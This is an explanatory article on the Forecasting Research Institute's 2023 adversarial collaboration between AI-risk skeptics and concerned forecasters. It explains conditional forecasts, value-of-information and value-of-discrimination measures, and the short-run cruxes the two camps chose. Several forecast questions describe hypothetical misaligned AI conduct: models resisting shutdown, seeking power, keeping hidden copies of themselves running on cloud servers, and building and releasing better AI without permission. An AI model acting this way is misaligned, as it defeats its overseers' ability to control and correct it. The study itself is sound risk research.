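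A camp may also be right about 2030 for reasons that have nothing to do with 2100. The median forecast that the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release was 80% among the concerned and 10% among the skeptics. An observer who began with even odds on which camp was right would move to 89% for the concerned camp if the answer were yes, and to 18% if it were no. Yet the median participant in each group would not change their long-run forecast whichever way the question resolved. The observer would learn which camp better understood American regulation, which is evidence about the risk of catastrophe only if the camps relied on the same understanding for their long-run forecasts.

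### A participant updating their own forecast

Participants don't have to choose between camps. They can ask what the answer to a short-run question, C, would do to their own forecast of the ultimate question, U, using the rule from the flu example:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Three of the probabilities determine the fourth. FRI asked each participant for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and calculated P(U | not C). For instance, someone who gives U 20%, C 35%, and U 28% if C happens must give U

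(20% − 35% × 28%) / 65% ≈ 15.7%

if C does not happen. Sometimes the calculation produced a negative number, which means that the person's forecasts contradicted one another. FRI then asked for a revision and discarded the forecasts if they still did not fit, which happened with 6 sets out of 647. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, treats such contradictions as useful. In one example there, a forecaster starts with 10% for U, thinks about a related event, and finds that the new forecasts imply 13%. Considering the event has already changed the forecaster's mind, which suggests that it matters.

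Ben and Carla agreed about C, but only Ben would learn from it. Two people who agree about C can also learn opposite things from it. For example, two forecasters might both give U 10% and C 20%. One would raise U to 30% if C happens and lower it to 5% if it does not. The other would lower U to 2% if C happens and raise it to 12% if it does not. Both sets of numbers satisfy the rule. The two forecasters agree today about the short run and about 2100, but they are certain to disagree about 2100 once C is resolved, by 28 percentage points if it happens and 7 if it does not. If both had said 30% and 5%, they would have learned just as much and still agreed.

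In the 2023 data, both camps gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. Because the two forecasts match, the answer will not help an observer choose between the camps. Rosenberg and colleagues report, however, that a yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of AI risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

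Members of the same camp can draw opposite conclusions from the same answer. FRI asked two concerned forecasters, given the aliases Vincent and Stella, whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. Vincent would raise his AI-risk forecast to 60% if it did and lower it to 13.9% if it did not, because he thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella would lower hers to 1% after a yes and raise it to 19.8% after a no. She noticed that the rules excluded output from AI systems beyond human control, so a yes would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. These figures imply initial forecasts of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella, so a yes would roughly triple the gap between them.

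Sometimes two people seem to interpret an answer differently when they are imagining different events. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who does not may picture an incident that barely meets the wording of the question. They might agree on the probability of a yes and disagree widely about the risk that would follow, yet still react identically to any actual event.

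### The ceiling on updates from a low forecast

The total-probability rule limits how often a skeptic can expect to become worried. Since P(not C) × P(U | not C) cannot be negative,

P(C) × P(U | C) ≤ P(U), and so P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U | C).

Someone whose forecast is 0.1% therefore cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to events that would raise it to 1%, because 0.1% / 1% = 10%. Reaching that limit would require the forecast to drop to zero in every other case. The limit applies to the combined chance of everything that might persuade the person by 2030. For a rise to 20%, the concerned group's closing median, the limit is 0.5%, or one in 200.

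Large downward moves can be much more likely. A person at 25% can consistently give up to a 76% chance of falling to 1%, provided their forecast otherwise rises to nearly 100%. Anyone with a forecast as low as the skeptics' must expect small updates on average, however open they are to evidence, so we should not read the skeptics' small expected updates as a sign of stubbornness.

If forecasters expect any likely changes to their forecast to be in one direction, they should already have moved it that way. One skeptic realized this during the study. On a call, this person had estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Then it occurred to them that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and they raised it tenfold.

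### Value of information

To rank questions, FRI needed a single number for how much a person expects to learn. It started from the log score, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A score closer to zero is better. VOI is the improvement a person expects in their log score on U from learning the answer to C:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

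where

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the score a person would expect to lose by keeping the old forecast q when the new forecast p is right. It is zero when the answer doesn't change the forecast. Molly, a co-author of the 2023 study, points out that the whole expression is the mutual information of C and U, a standard measure of how much two events depend on each other. FRI's figures and the code in Molly's post both use base-10 logarithms, although a comment there gives the unit as bits, which would require base 2 and make the numbers about 3.3 times as large.

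The forecaster from earlier gave 20% for U and 35% for C. If C happens, U rises to 28% and D is 0.0080. If it doesn't, U falls to 15.7% and D is 0.0027. Weighting the two D values by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045, which matches the figure Rosenberg and colleagues report for the same example.

That number means little without something to compare it with. The best possible question would reveal U itself, and its VOI depends only on the person's current forecast:

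maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U)).

At 20% the maximum is 0.217, so the question achieves 0.0045 / 0.217, or 2.08% of the maximum. FRI calls this the percent of maximum, and it does not depend on the base of the logarithm. A question that revealed the outcome with certainty would be almost fifty times as informative, but this example is in line with the questions that the median concerned participant found most useful. McCaslin and colleagues also used VOI to rate questions in their later study.

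FRI's VOI weights updates by their likelihood, so a question that could change a forecast a lot can score lower than one that would change it only slightly. Suppose someone at 10% considers two questions. The first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 90%. The second is equally likely to move the forecast to 15% or 5%, and it has about eight times the VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues use the terms "red flag" and "green flag" for events that would greatly raise or lower a person's forecast, however unlikely they are. A regulator deciding what to watch for might reasonably care more about red flags than about VOI. VOI is more useful for explaining today's disagreement, because a question that almost everyone expects to resolve the same way will probably not change anyone's forecast.

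The two camps may also disagree about how much one of them will learn. Suppose a person puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise that to 1% after a yes on the METR question. If this person gives a yes the skeptics' median probability of 1%, the VOI is about 0.00006. With the concerned group's median of 25% and the same reactions, the VOI is about 0.0015, some 24 times as large. FRI also calculated this alternative and suggested that a big difference between the two figures is an opportunity for a bet, because one side thinks the other will be more surprised than that other side itself expects.

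### Why FRI used a log scale

Many participants made their updates at the very bottom of the probability range, and Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. A linear scale, which counts percentage points, would treat the second change as thirty times as large. Their log measure reduces this difference without reversing it, as the formula for D shows:

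| Change in forecast | Percentage points | D | D as a share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.00017 | 4.9% |
| 15% to 18% | 3 | 0.0015 | 0.8% |

On the log measure, the change from 15% to 18% still has almost nine times the VOI of the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. The doubling is larger only as a percent of maximum, because a person at 0.1% has so little uncertainty to begin with. So when we compare skeptics with concerned participants, choosing between VOI and percent of maximum can matter as much as choosing between log and linear.

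The maximum VOI is 0.0034 for someone whose forecast for U is 0.1% and 0.24 for someone whose forecast is 25%, a ratio of about 70. On a linear scale the ratio would be nearly 190, because learning the truth about U would change the first person's forecast by 0.2 percentage points on average and the second person's by 37.5. A linear ranking would make almost every question look worthless to the skeptics, which is a good reason to avoid it when studying what they believe. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe might prefer it, since a change of three percentage points in the risk affects expected deaths thirty times as much as a change of a tenth of a point.

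### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. VOD measures whether two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. FRI defined the disagreement between forecasts a and b by using D in both directions:

disagreement(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a).

This adds what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It also equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds, so it reflects both percentage points and ratios. VOD is the disagreement today minus the expected disagreement after the answer:

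VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement after a yes + P(not C) × disagreement after a no].

If a question's VOD is positive, the two sides should expect to move closer together once the question resolves, and FRI calls it a convergent crux. If the VOD is negative, they should expect to move further apart. VOD is highest when they are sure to agree afterwards, in which case it equals their entire current disagreement.

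The formula needs one value of P(C), but the two people may have different ones. FRI combined them using the geometric mean of their odds, the square root of the two odds multiplied together. The result is closer to the more extreme forecast than a simple average is. For the METR medians of 25% and 1%, it is about 5.5%, compared with a simple average of 13%. The lower value gives less weight to what would happen if the question resolved yes.

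Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect question with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. If it did not, Alice would go to about 0.1% and Bob to about 0.7%. They agree about what the evidence would mean but disagree about whether the growth will come. Alice gives it a 1% chance and Bob 44%, which combine to about 8%. The question's VOD is 99.3% of the maximum. Alice expects the dispute to end with Bob lowering his estimate to about hers, while Bob thinks there is a fair chance that Alice will have to raise hers to 90%.

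A sharp disagreement about C is not enough for this. In another invented pair, one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence will arrive and the other gives it 1%. The first forecasts a 60% chance of doom whether it arrives or not. The second would forecast 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Its arrival would end their disagreement about doom. If it didn't arrive, their disagreement would increase from 1.28 to about 1.5, because the first person would stay at 60% while the second fell to 0.4%. The combined P(C) is 50%, and the VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the maximum.

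The choice of scale makes a modest difference. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the METR question for one skeptic and one concerned participant whose long-run forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. The log measure of their disagreement falls by 5.35% in expectation. The report takes the same percentage off 22.7 points, which leaves 21.48. If we instead average the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities (30.3 points if the question resolves yes and 19.2 if it resolves no), the expected gap is about 21.7 points, a fall of 4.6%.

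VOD also links short-run agreement to long-run disagreement more closely than VOI does. If two people give C the same probability and their forecasts are consistent, VOD cannot be positive. Suppose Alice and Bob, still at 1% and 40%, both gave C a 10% chance and would both move to 9% if it happened. If it did not happen, their forecasts would have to be about 0.1% and 43.4%. The gap between them would have a 10% chance of closing and a 90% chance of growing from 39 points to 43.3, so its expected size would still be 39 points. On the log measure, the expected gap would rise from 0.71 to 1.11.

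This is because today's gap is the weighted average of the two later gaps when both people use the same weights. If Alice and Bob might swap sides, the average size of the gap can grow. The same limit applies to the log measure because it is convex, so its average over the two answers is never below its value at today's forecasts. A particular answer can still bring the two people together, but they cannot expect the question to do so on average. A question can be a convergent crux only if the two already disagree on it. In 2023 the camps' medians were identical on three questions, and the median VOD between a skeptic and a concerned participant was zero for one of them and negative for the other two.

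## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: design and short-run forecasts

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree work on one study together, where they would usually run separate studies and criticise each other's results. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Nobody can design a test of whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so FRI asked its two camps to look for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts.

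The work ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues' 2024 report includes the median forecasts and the wording of every question. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* with a slightly different team of authors. Its subtitle is more sober, referring to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls".

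### Two groups of eleven

FRI picked participants for their willingness to collaborate as well as for their views, because it wanted people who disagreed strongly but could discuss their disagreement calmly. To fill the concerned group, it used recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff and also searched among AI safety researchers and generalists, including some at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. The participants were probably more patient and articulate than the average person on either side of the debate.

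FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant worked 31. Some of the difference comes from preparation, because FRI asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on the possible effects of advanced AI, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government body.

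Giving the skeptics extra teaching was a sensible response to the complaint that the tournament's superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern, but the concerned group received no equivalent. If that group had overlooked something, such as the record of earlier predictions of technological disaster, it had to learn about it from the skeptics in discussion.

Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and occasionally stepped in when an exchange became hostile. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes together. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

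### The ultimate question, before and after

The participants first forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which was the ultimate question. For AI to count as the cause, more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks.

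Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 167. Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, but even that description is doubtful because both groups' averages fell. The concerned group's average fell by about five percentage points, and the skeptics' fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, mainly because the two skeptics with the highest forecasts lowered them.

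With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and one person can move it. The same participant gave the concerned group's median forecast at both the start and the end, and moved from 25% to 20%. If each group were a random sample of like-minded people, which it was not, the median of the wider group would lie between the sample's third-lowest and third-highest forecasts about 93% of the time. For the closing forecasts, that range is 10% to 30% for the concerned and 0.02% to 1% for the skeptics. The gap between the groups is far too large to be explained by who happened to take part, but the exact medians could easily have been different.

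Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked why, three of the six cited the public and political response to AI rather than anything a skeptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were beginning to discuss regulation, and at the end of May many leading figures in AI signed the statement on extinction risk. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown of AI research now seemed more likely. The group's median participant had "fairly high" expectations that important people would take the risk seriously, and those people exceeded them. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation.

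One of the other three moved from 65% to 55% because the forum discussions and short-run questions made it seem more likely that AI could take control without promptly killing everyone. Another had compared AI with the arrival of *Homo sapiens* and found that other human species fared less badly than the forecaster had thought. The third gave no reason.

Of the eleven skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% because they worried about a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior. Another raised their forecast after discussions about whether AI systems would tend to seek power, then lowered it below its starting level because they expected new restrictions to slow the technology down. A third doubled their forecast after seeing that most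 people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds", but still ended at a fifth of their starting level because they had made larger cuts earlier.

Of the 22 participants, 15 changed their estimates, but few did so because an opponent had persuaded them. This may be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually collected new evidence together, whereas FRI's participants had only arguments, existing evidence and the news.

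### From 250 ideas to 37 sets of forecasts

The search for short-run questions started with about 250 ideas from the participants and FRI's staff. FRI also considered suggestions from the AI experts in its conditional trees project. Every two weeks, it quickly turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into yes-or-no questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, giving the probability of a yes and the conditional forecast needed to measure how informative the answer would be. After three rounds, FRI had 33 of these "flash" questions.

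FRI then asked four questions in more depth, with about an hour for each. Three were reworked flash questions. The fourth was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, so it is not a short-run question. The other 36 sets of forecasts concern events by about 2030.

The 36 questions can show whether people who disagree about 2100 also disagree about the nearer events that they themselves consider relevant. They are a poor guide to how often the camps would agree about 2030 in general, because FRI and the participants were looking for questions that mattered to the dispute.

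### How far apart the camps were

One way to sort the questions is by the gap between the two camps' medians. Here the camps count as close if the gap is at most 5 percentage points, far apart if it is at least 20, and moderately apart otherwise. They are close on 9 of the 36 questions, moderately apart on 18 and far apart on 9. The proportions are almost the same (8, 17 and 8) if only the 33 flash questions are used, so that no subject counts twice.

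The table below has examples from each group. One example concerns instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

| Event by about 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| **Close** | | |
| AI can reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% |
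| One US party's supporters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% |
| At least 15% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% |
| Armed conflict between Taiwan and China | 30% | 25% |
| **Moderately apart** | | |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
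| AI solves the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium problem | 10% | 20% |
| AI-controlled robotics can assemble a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| **Far apart** | | |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| At least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI models showing instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% |
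| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% |
| The METR question (in-depth version) | 25% | 1% |

In the 2023 study, skeptics and concerned experts disagreed about the years to 2030. They gave similar forecasts on a quarter of the questions and differed by 20 points or more on another quarter. The evidence that the two camps expect the same near future comes from the tournament, not from this study.

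A rule based on percentage points can count forecasts of a rare event as close even when one is many times the other. In the in-depth version of a question about two successive AI disasters, the second larger, the median forecasts were 5% for the concerned group and 0.25% for the skeptics. These count as close, although the concerned group thought the disasters 20 times as likely. If forecasts are compared by odds instead, with a factor of two or less counted as close and ten or more as far apart, eight questions are close and eight are far apart. The disasters question moves from close to far apart, but the overall division hardly changes, so the choice of rule affects individual questions more than the conclusion.

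Subject matter explains much of the pattern. Of the eight flash questions on which the camps were far apart, four are about AI systems that seek power or resources, or what experts think about that tendency, two are about American regulation, and two are about what superforecasters will believe in 2030. None is simply about how capable AI will be at some task. The skeptics sometimes expected more of AI's abilities than the concerned group did, as with programming and famous mathematical problems. They gave lower forecasts on robotics and on whether AI would write review articles and hit apps by itself (5% against the concerned group's 20%), but these gaps are modest compared with the one on required testing.

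So the skeptics generally expected AI to become capable without behaving dangerously. At least in their ten-minute forecasts, they also expected it to prompt little regulation.

The concerned group's median forecast was higher than the skeptics' on 29 of the 36 questions, lower on four and equal on three. It was also higher on questions with no obvious link to AI. The concerned group gave an 11.5% chance that two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would be in a declared war with each other for at least a year, and the skeptics gave 2%. It gave a 25% chance that American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, against the skeptics' 10%. The concerned group even gave a higher chance, 20% against 3%, that at least three of five prominent alignment researchers named in the question would halve their estimates of the risk.

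One explanation is that the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, were used to starting from how rarely things change. They would have had an extra reason to give a low probability when a question required an official declaration of war, since states now seldom declare war formally. Part of the short-run disagreement may therefore come from how readily people predict any departure from the status quo. This cannot explain all of it, because the skeptics gave a 25% chance to a conflict over Taiwan and a 70% chance to reliable AI programmers.

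Individual forecasts overlapped much more than the medians suggest. On the METR question, eight of the 11 skeptics gave 4% or less, but a skeptic with the alias Blake gave 15%, while Ume, in the concerned group, gave only 6%. Skeptics who gave high numbers and concerned participants who gave low ones often disagreed more about the test than about the AI systems. Ume doubted that anyone would run such a test in an open environment on a system able to pass it, unless that system was already safe. Another concerned participant thought a model would find it hard to keep hidden copies of itself running on cloud computers, which log activity. Blake thought testers might push a model into behaviour that met the criteria, and said their forecast would be "far, far lower" if the model had to act unprompted.

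The two groups' forecasts on economic growth by 2070, by contrast, did not overlap. They ranged from 15% to 75% among the concerned and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics. This question had by far the latest deadline, so the result fits the tournament's pattern of disagreement growing as deadlines got later, though it was also the only question of its kind.

### Questions that FRI asked twice

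Three of the in-depth questions repeated a flash question with small changes, so they give some idea of how stable the forecasts were.

| Question | Concerned: flash, then in-depth | Skeptics: flash, then in-depth |
|---|---|---|
| The METR question | 40%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger | 9%, then 5% | 0.2%, then 0.25% |
| US government adopts several of 12 proposed AI policies | 65%, then 36% | 15%, then 50% |

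On the METR question, the concerned median fell by 15 points between the two versions. The second version accepted a finding from any body with similar aims, which makes a yes more likely, but it also came with detailed rules, including one that makes a yes less likely by requiring the AI to show its abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. Even so, a shift of 15 points is at least as large as the gap between the camps on 16 of the 18 questions where they were moderately apart. A ten-point difference on a single flash question is therefore weak evidence that the camps disagree.

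The third pair concerns 12 ideas for American AI policy listed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The flash question was whether at least four of them would be in force by 2030, and the in-depth question was whether the federal government would have formally implemented at least five by the end of that year. Five is harder to reach than four, so apart from any effect of the later deadline, the forecasts should have stayed the same or fallen. The concerned group's median fell by 29 points, but the skeptics' median rose by 35. The skeptics went from being far more doubtful about regulation than the concerned group to being somewhat more confident.

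Several things could have caused this reversal. Governments were paying increasing attention to AI, participants had an hour instead of ten minutes, and some may have read Muehlhauser's list properly for the first time. The reversal is a reason to doubt the largest gap in the study, the one on required testing, because those forecasts of 80% and 10% also came from a ten-minute exercise about American regulation, and FRI never repeated the question in depth. The gap on the METR question is more reliable because it remained large when participants had more time.

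The Forecasting Research Institute's replication package, *adversarial-collab*, contains the analysis code and each participant's forecasts under an alias, so readers can re-sort the questions in the original data by a different rule.

### Why the tournament had found more agreement

In the tournament, which had ended about six months before the collaboration began, the most and least concerned participants had given similar forecasts on 45 short-run indicators. FRI's staff wrote the tournament's questions in advance to cover a wide range of developments. In 2023 the participants helped to look for cruxes, questions that would change people's minds. A question can only be expected to bring two people closer if they disagree about its answer, so a search for cruxes will tend to turn up more disagreement than a broad set of questions would.

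The questions also covered different subjects. In 2022 the camps agreed most clearly about scores on AI benchmarks. In 2023 they were again fairly close on some questions about ability, but were furthest apart on questions about dangerous behaviour and government action. To that extent the two results are compatible, because people can agree about how good AI will be at mathematics or programming and disagree about what it will do with those skills.

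The form of the question may matter as much as its subject. Tournament questions often asked for a quantity or a date, such as the cost of the largest training run or the year of a first gold medal, and FRI compared the typical answers. The 2023 questions asked for the probability that something would happen, often something unusual. Suppose two people expect the largest training run to cost about $50 million, but one gives a 1% chance that it will cost more than a billion and the other gives 10%. Their best estimates agree, but their probabilities of a run costing over a billion differ tenfold. There was a hint of this in the tournament, where experts and superforecasters differed 35-fold on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

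The participants were also chosen differently. In 2022 FRI grouped whoever had taken part by how worried they were, while in 2023 it recruited people for each side. The two sides' medians on the ultimate question were therefore much further apart than those of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters, although the two studies defined the disaster differently. If short-run forecasts vary even slightly with long-run concern, more extreme groups will show it more clearly. But the tournament's comparison also used its most and least concerned participants, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the contrast.

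FRI's data cannot separate these explanations because the people, the questions and the date all differed between the two studies. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the interval could also have pushed the camps apart, particularly on regulation, which had become an active political issue by the spring of 2023. Separating the explanations would require asking the same people about both the tournament's 45 indicators and the 2023 cruxes in the same month.

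## How much the answers in 2030 were expected to change either side's mind

In the 2023 study, the two camps' long-run forecasts stayed far apart even when both assumed the same events by 2030. If the camps disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030, those forecasts should have come together. Across the 36 sets of short-run forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, neither answer to any question brings the camps' median estimates of the risk within a factor of ten of each other. The estimates come closest if AI kills large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant would then put the risk at 17% and the median skeptic at 1.3%.

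Those figures show what people would think after an event, however unlikely they consider it. Value of information (VOI) also accounts for how likely each answer is. By that measure, the median member of either camp could expect to learn no more than 2.5% as much from any short-run question as from a reliable answer to the ultimate question.

### What each camp expected to learn from

The table lists the five questions with the highest median VOI in each camp, excluding the question on economic growth that resolves in 2070. The figures are medians of the percent of maximum.

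| Question, resolving by about 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics' top five** | | |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 0.03% | 0.09% |
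| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 0.04% | 0.38% |
| The US and China belong to an intergovernmental body on AI safety with a budget above $20 million | 0.03% | 0.71% |
| **Concerned participants' top five** | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are in a declared war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
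| The METR question (in-depth version) | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| The METR question (flash version) | 0.05% | 1.74% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 0.01% | 1.51% |

In each camp, the most informative question was whether people with a similar outlook would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely be treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than merely conforming. Participants had little such trust in the other camp. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecast at all. One of them, with the alias Gus, wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned participants were a little more willing to learn from superforecasters.

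Questions about whether superforecasters will become more concerned about AI by 2030 don't help much in deciding what to watch for, because the forecasts don't show what would persuade them. One such question resolves yes only if the median superforecaster puts the chance of extinction through AI at 5% or more. Assuming that had happened, the median skeptic still gave only a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

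Rosenberg and colleagues found no overlap between the two lists, apart from each side's trust in its own kind. They concluded that investigating one side's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other. But they ranked the questions by absolute VOI, which depends heavily on a person's starting probability, and the skeptics' ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%. If we rank by percent of maximum instead, the two camps share one crux, the METR question, which concerns a test of real AI systems. Both versions of it are in the top five for both camps. Among the skeptics, the in-depth version comes second and the flash version only just makes the top five.

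Individual participants could often find a question that suited them better than their group's favourite. Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's single best short-run question and found a median of 9.53% of the maximum for the skeptics and 5.29% for the concerned group. They describe imaginary questions of roughly that quality:

- A concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their forecast to about 6%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%.
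- A skeptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise their forecast to 3.37%. Otherwise it falls to 0.41%.

These medians probably overstate how much the questions would change anyone's mind. Most of the forecasts took about ten minutes, and the highest of some three dozen rough numbers tends to be too high by chance. The medians also measure how much one person would learn, not how much closer the two groups would come to agreeing. Rosenberg and colleagues say elsewhere that a single question could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups, but that range matches the VOI results, and their separate measure of convergence gives lower figures for nearly every question.

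### Questions worth nothing to the median participant

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median participant in both camps:

- whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030;
- whether AI alone would write five review articles in journals with above-average impact and five apps that reach Apple's top ten;
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment;
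- whether supporters of one American party would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority;
- whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show instrumental convergence in AI models;
- whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation.

The list includes required testing, where the camps' short-run forecasts differed most, and the peer-reviewed examples, where they differed by 51 points. The concerned group's most informative questions include one about an accepted solution to the alignment problem, on which both camps gave the same forecast.

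Rosenberg and colleagues had expected the answer to the economic growth question to shift participants' views more, since public arguments about advanced AI often focus on growth. More than half of the participants in each group thought growth had little to do with AI risk. Many also thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, and one pointed out that the American economy had grown faster during the internet boom of the late 1990s.

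The two questions on instrumental convergence may have failed because of their wording. Both camps thought the idea itself was important, and they found related questions about power-seeking behaviour more informative. Ume, a concerned participant, thought peer-reviewed examples would be easy to produce and so would prove little. Wesley, from the same camp, said the forecast depended so much on who judged the examples that it was close to meaningless.

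Questions about what AI will be able to do also scored low. Those on reliable programming, famous mathematical problems, forecasting skill and robotics all scored zero for the median skeptic and less than half a percent of the maximum for the median concerned participant. In the 2022 tournament, the camps agreed most clearly about AI benchmark scores. The two studies used different questions, but if AI's abilities matter as little to the long-run dispute as the 2023 forecasts imply, this agreement is not very surprising and does not bring the camps closer to agreeing about 2100.

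### Large changes of mind that participants thought unlikely

Some red and green flags (events that would greatly raise or lower a forecast) ranked low because participants did not expect them. The table gives a separate median for each column, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by about 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
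|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR question resolves yes (in-depth) | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (in-depth) | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
| AI influences a democratic election on its own | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% | 2% | 20% / 20.9% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% | 12% | 10% / 25.8% |
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 5% | 9% / 21.8% |
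| Declared war between two major powers | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| A capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the input | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 10% | 8% / 23.8% |

The skeptics' large changes are upward, by about a factor of ten, and follow events in which AI turns out to be more dangerous or less well controlled than they expect. The concerned group's large changes are downward, except in the case of war. The language model would reassure them because the question also required solid theoretical grounds for believing that it would never fail, and several thought this would mean researchers properly understood such models.

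A yes on the METR question would raise the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance, so the question was expected to change skeptics' minds little. The tenfold rise also compares two medians, and many skeptics would change their forecasts far less. Flint, whose value of information (VOI) for this question was the median among skeptics, would go from 1.10% to 1.30%.

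### Which answers would bring the camps closer

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), the expected fall in disagreement from learning a question's answer, for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, 33 in its in-depth version and 16 in its flash version. The runner-up, whether AI would write and release better AI without permission, was the best for only seven pairs.

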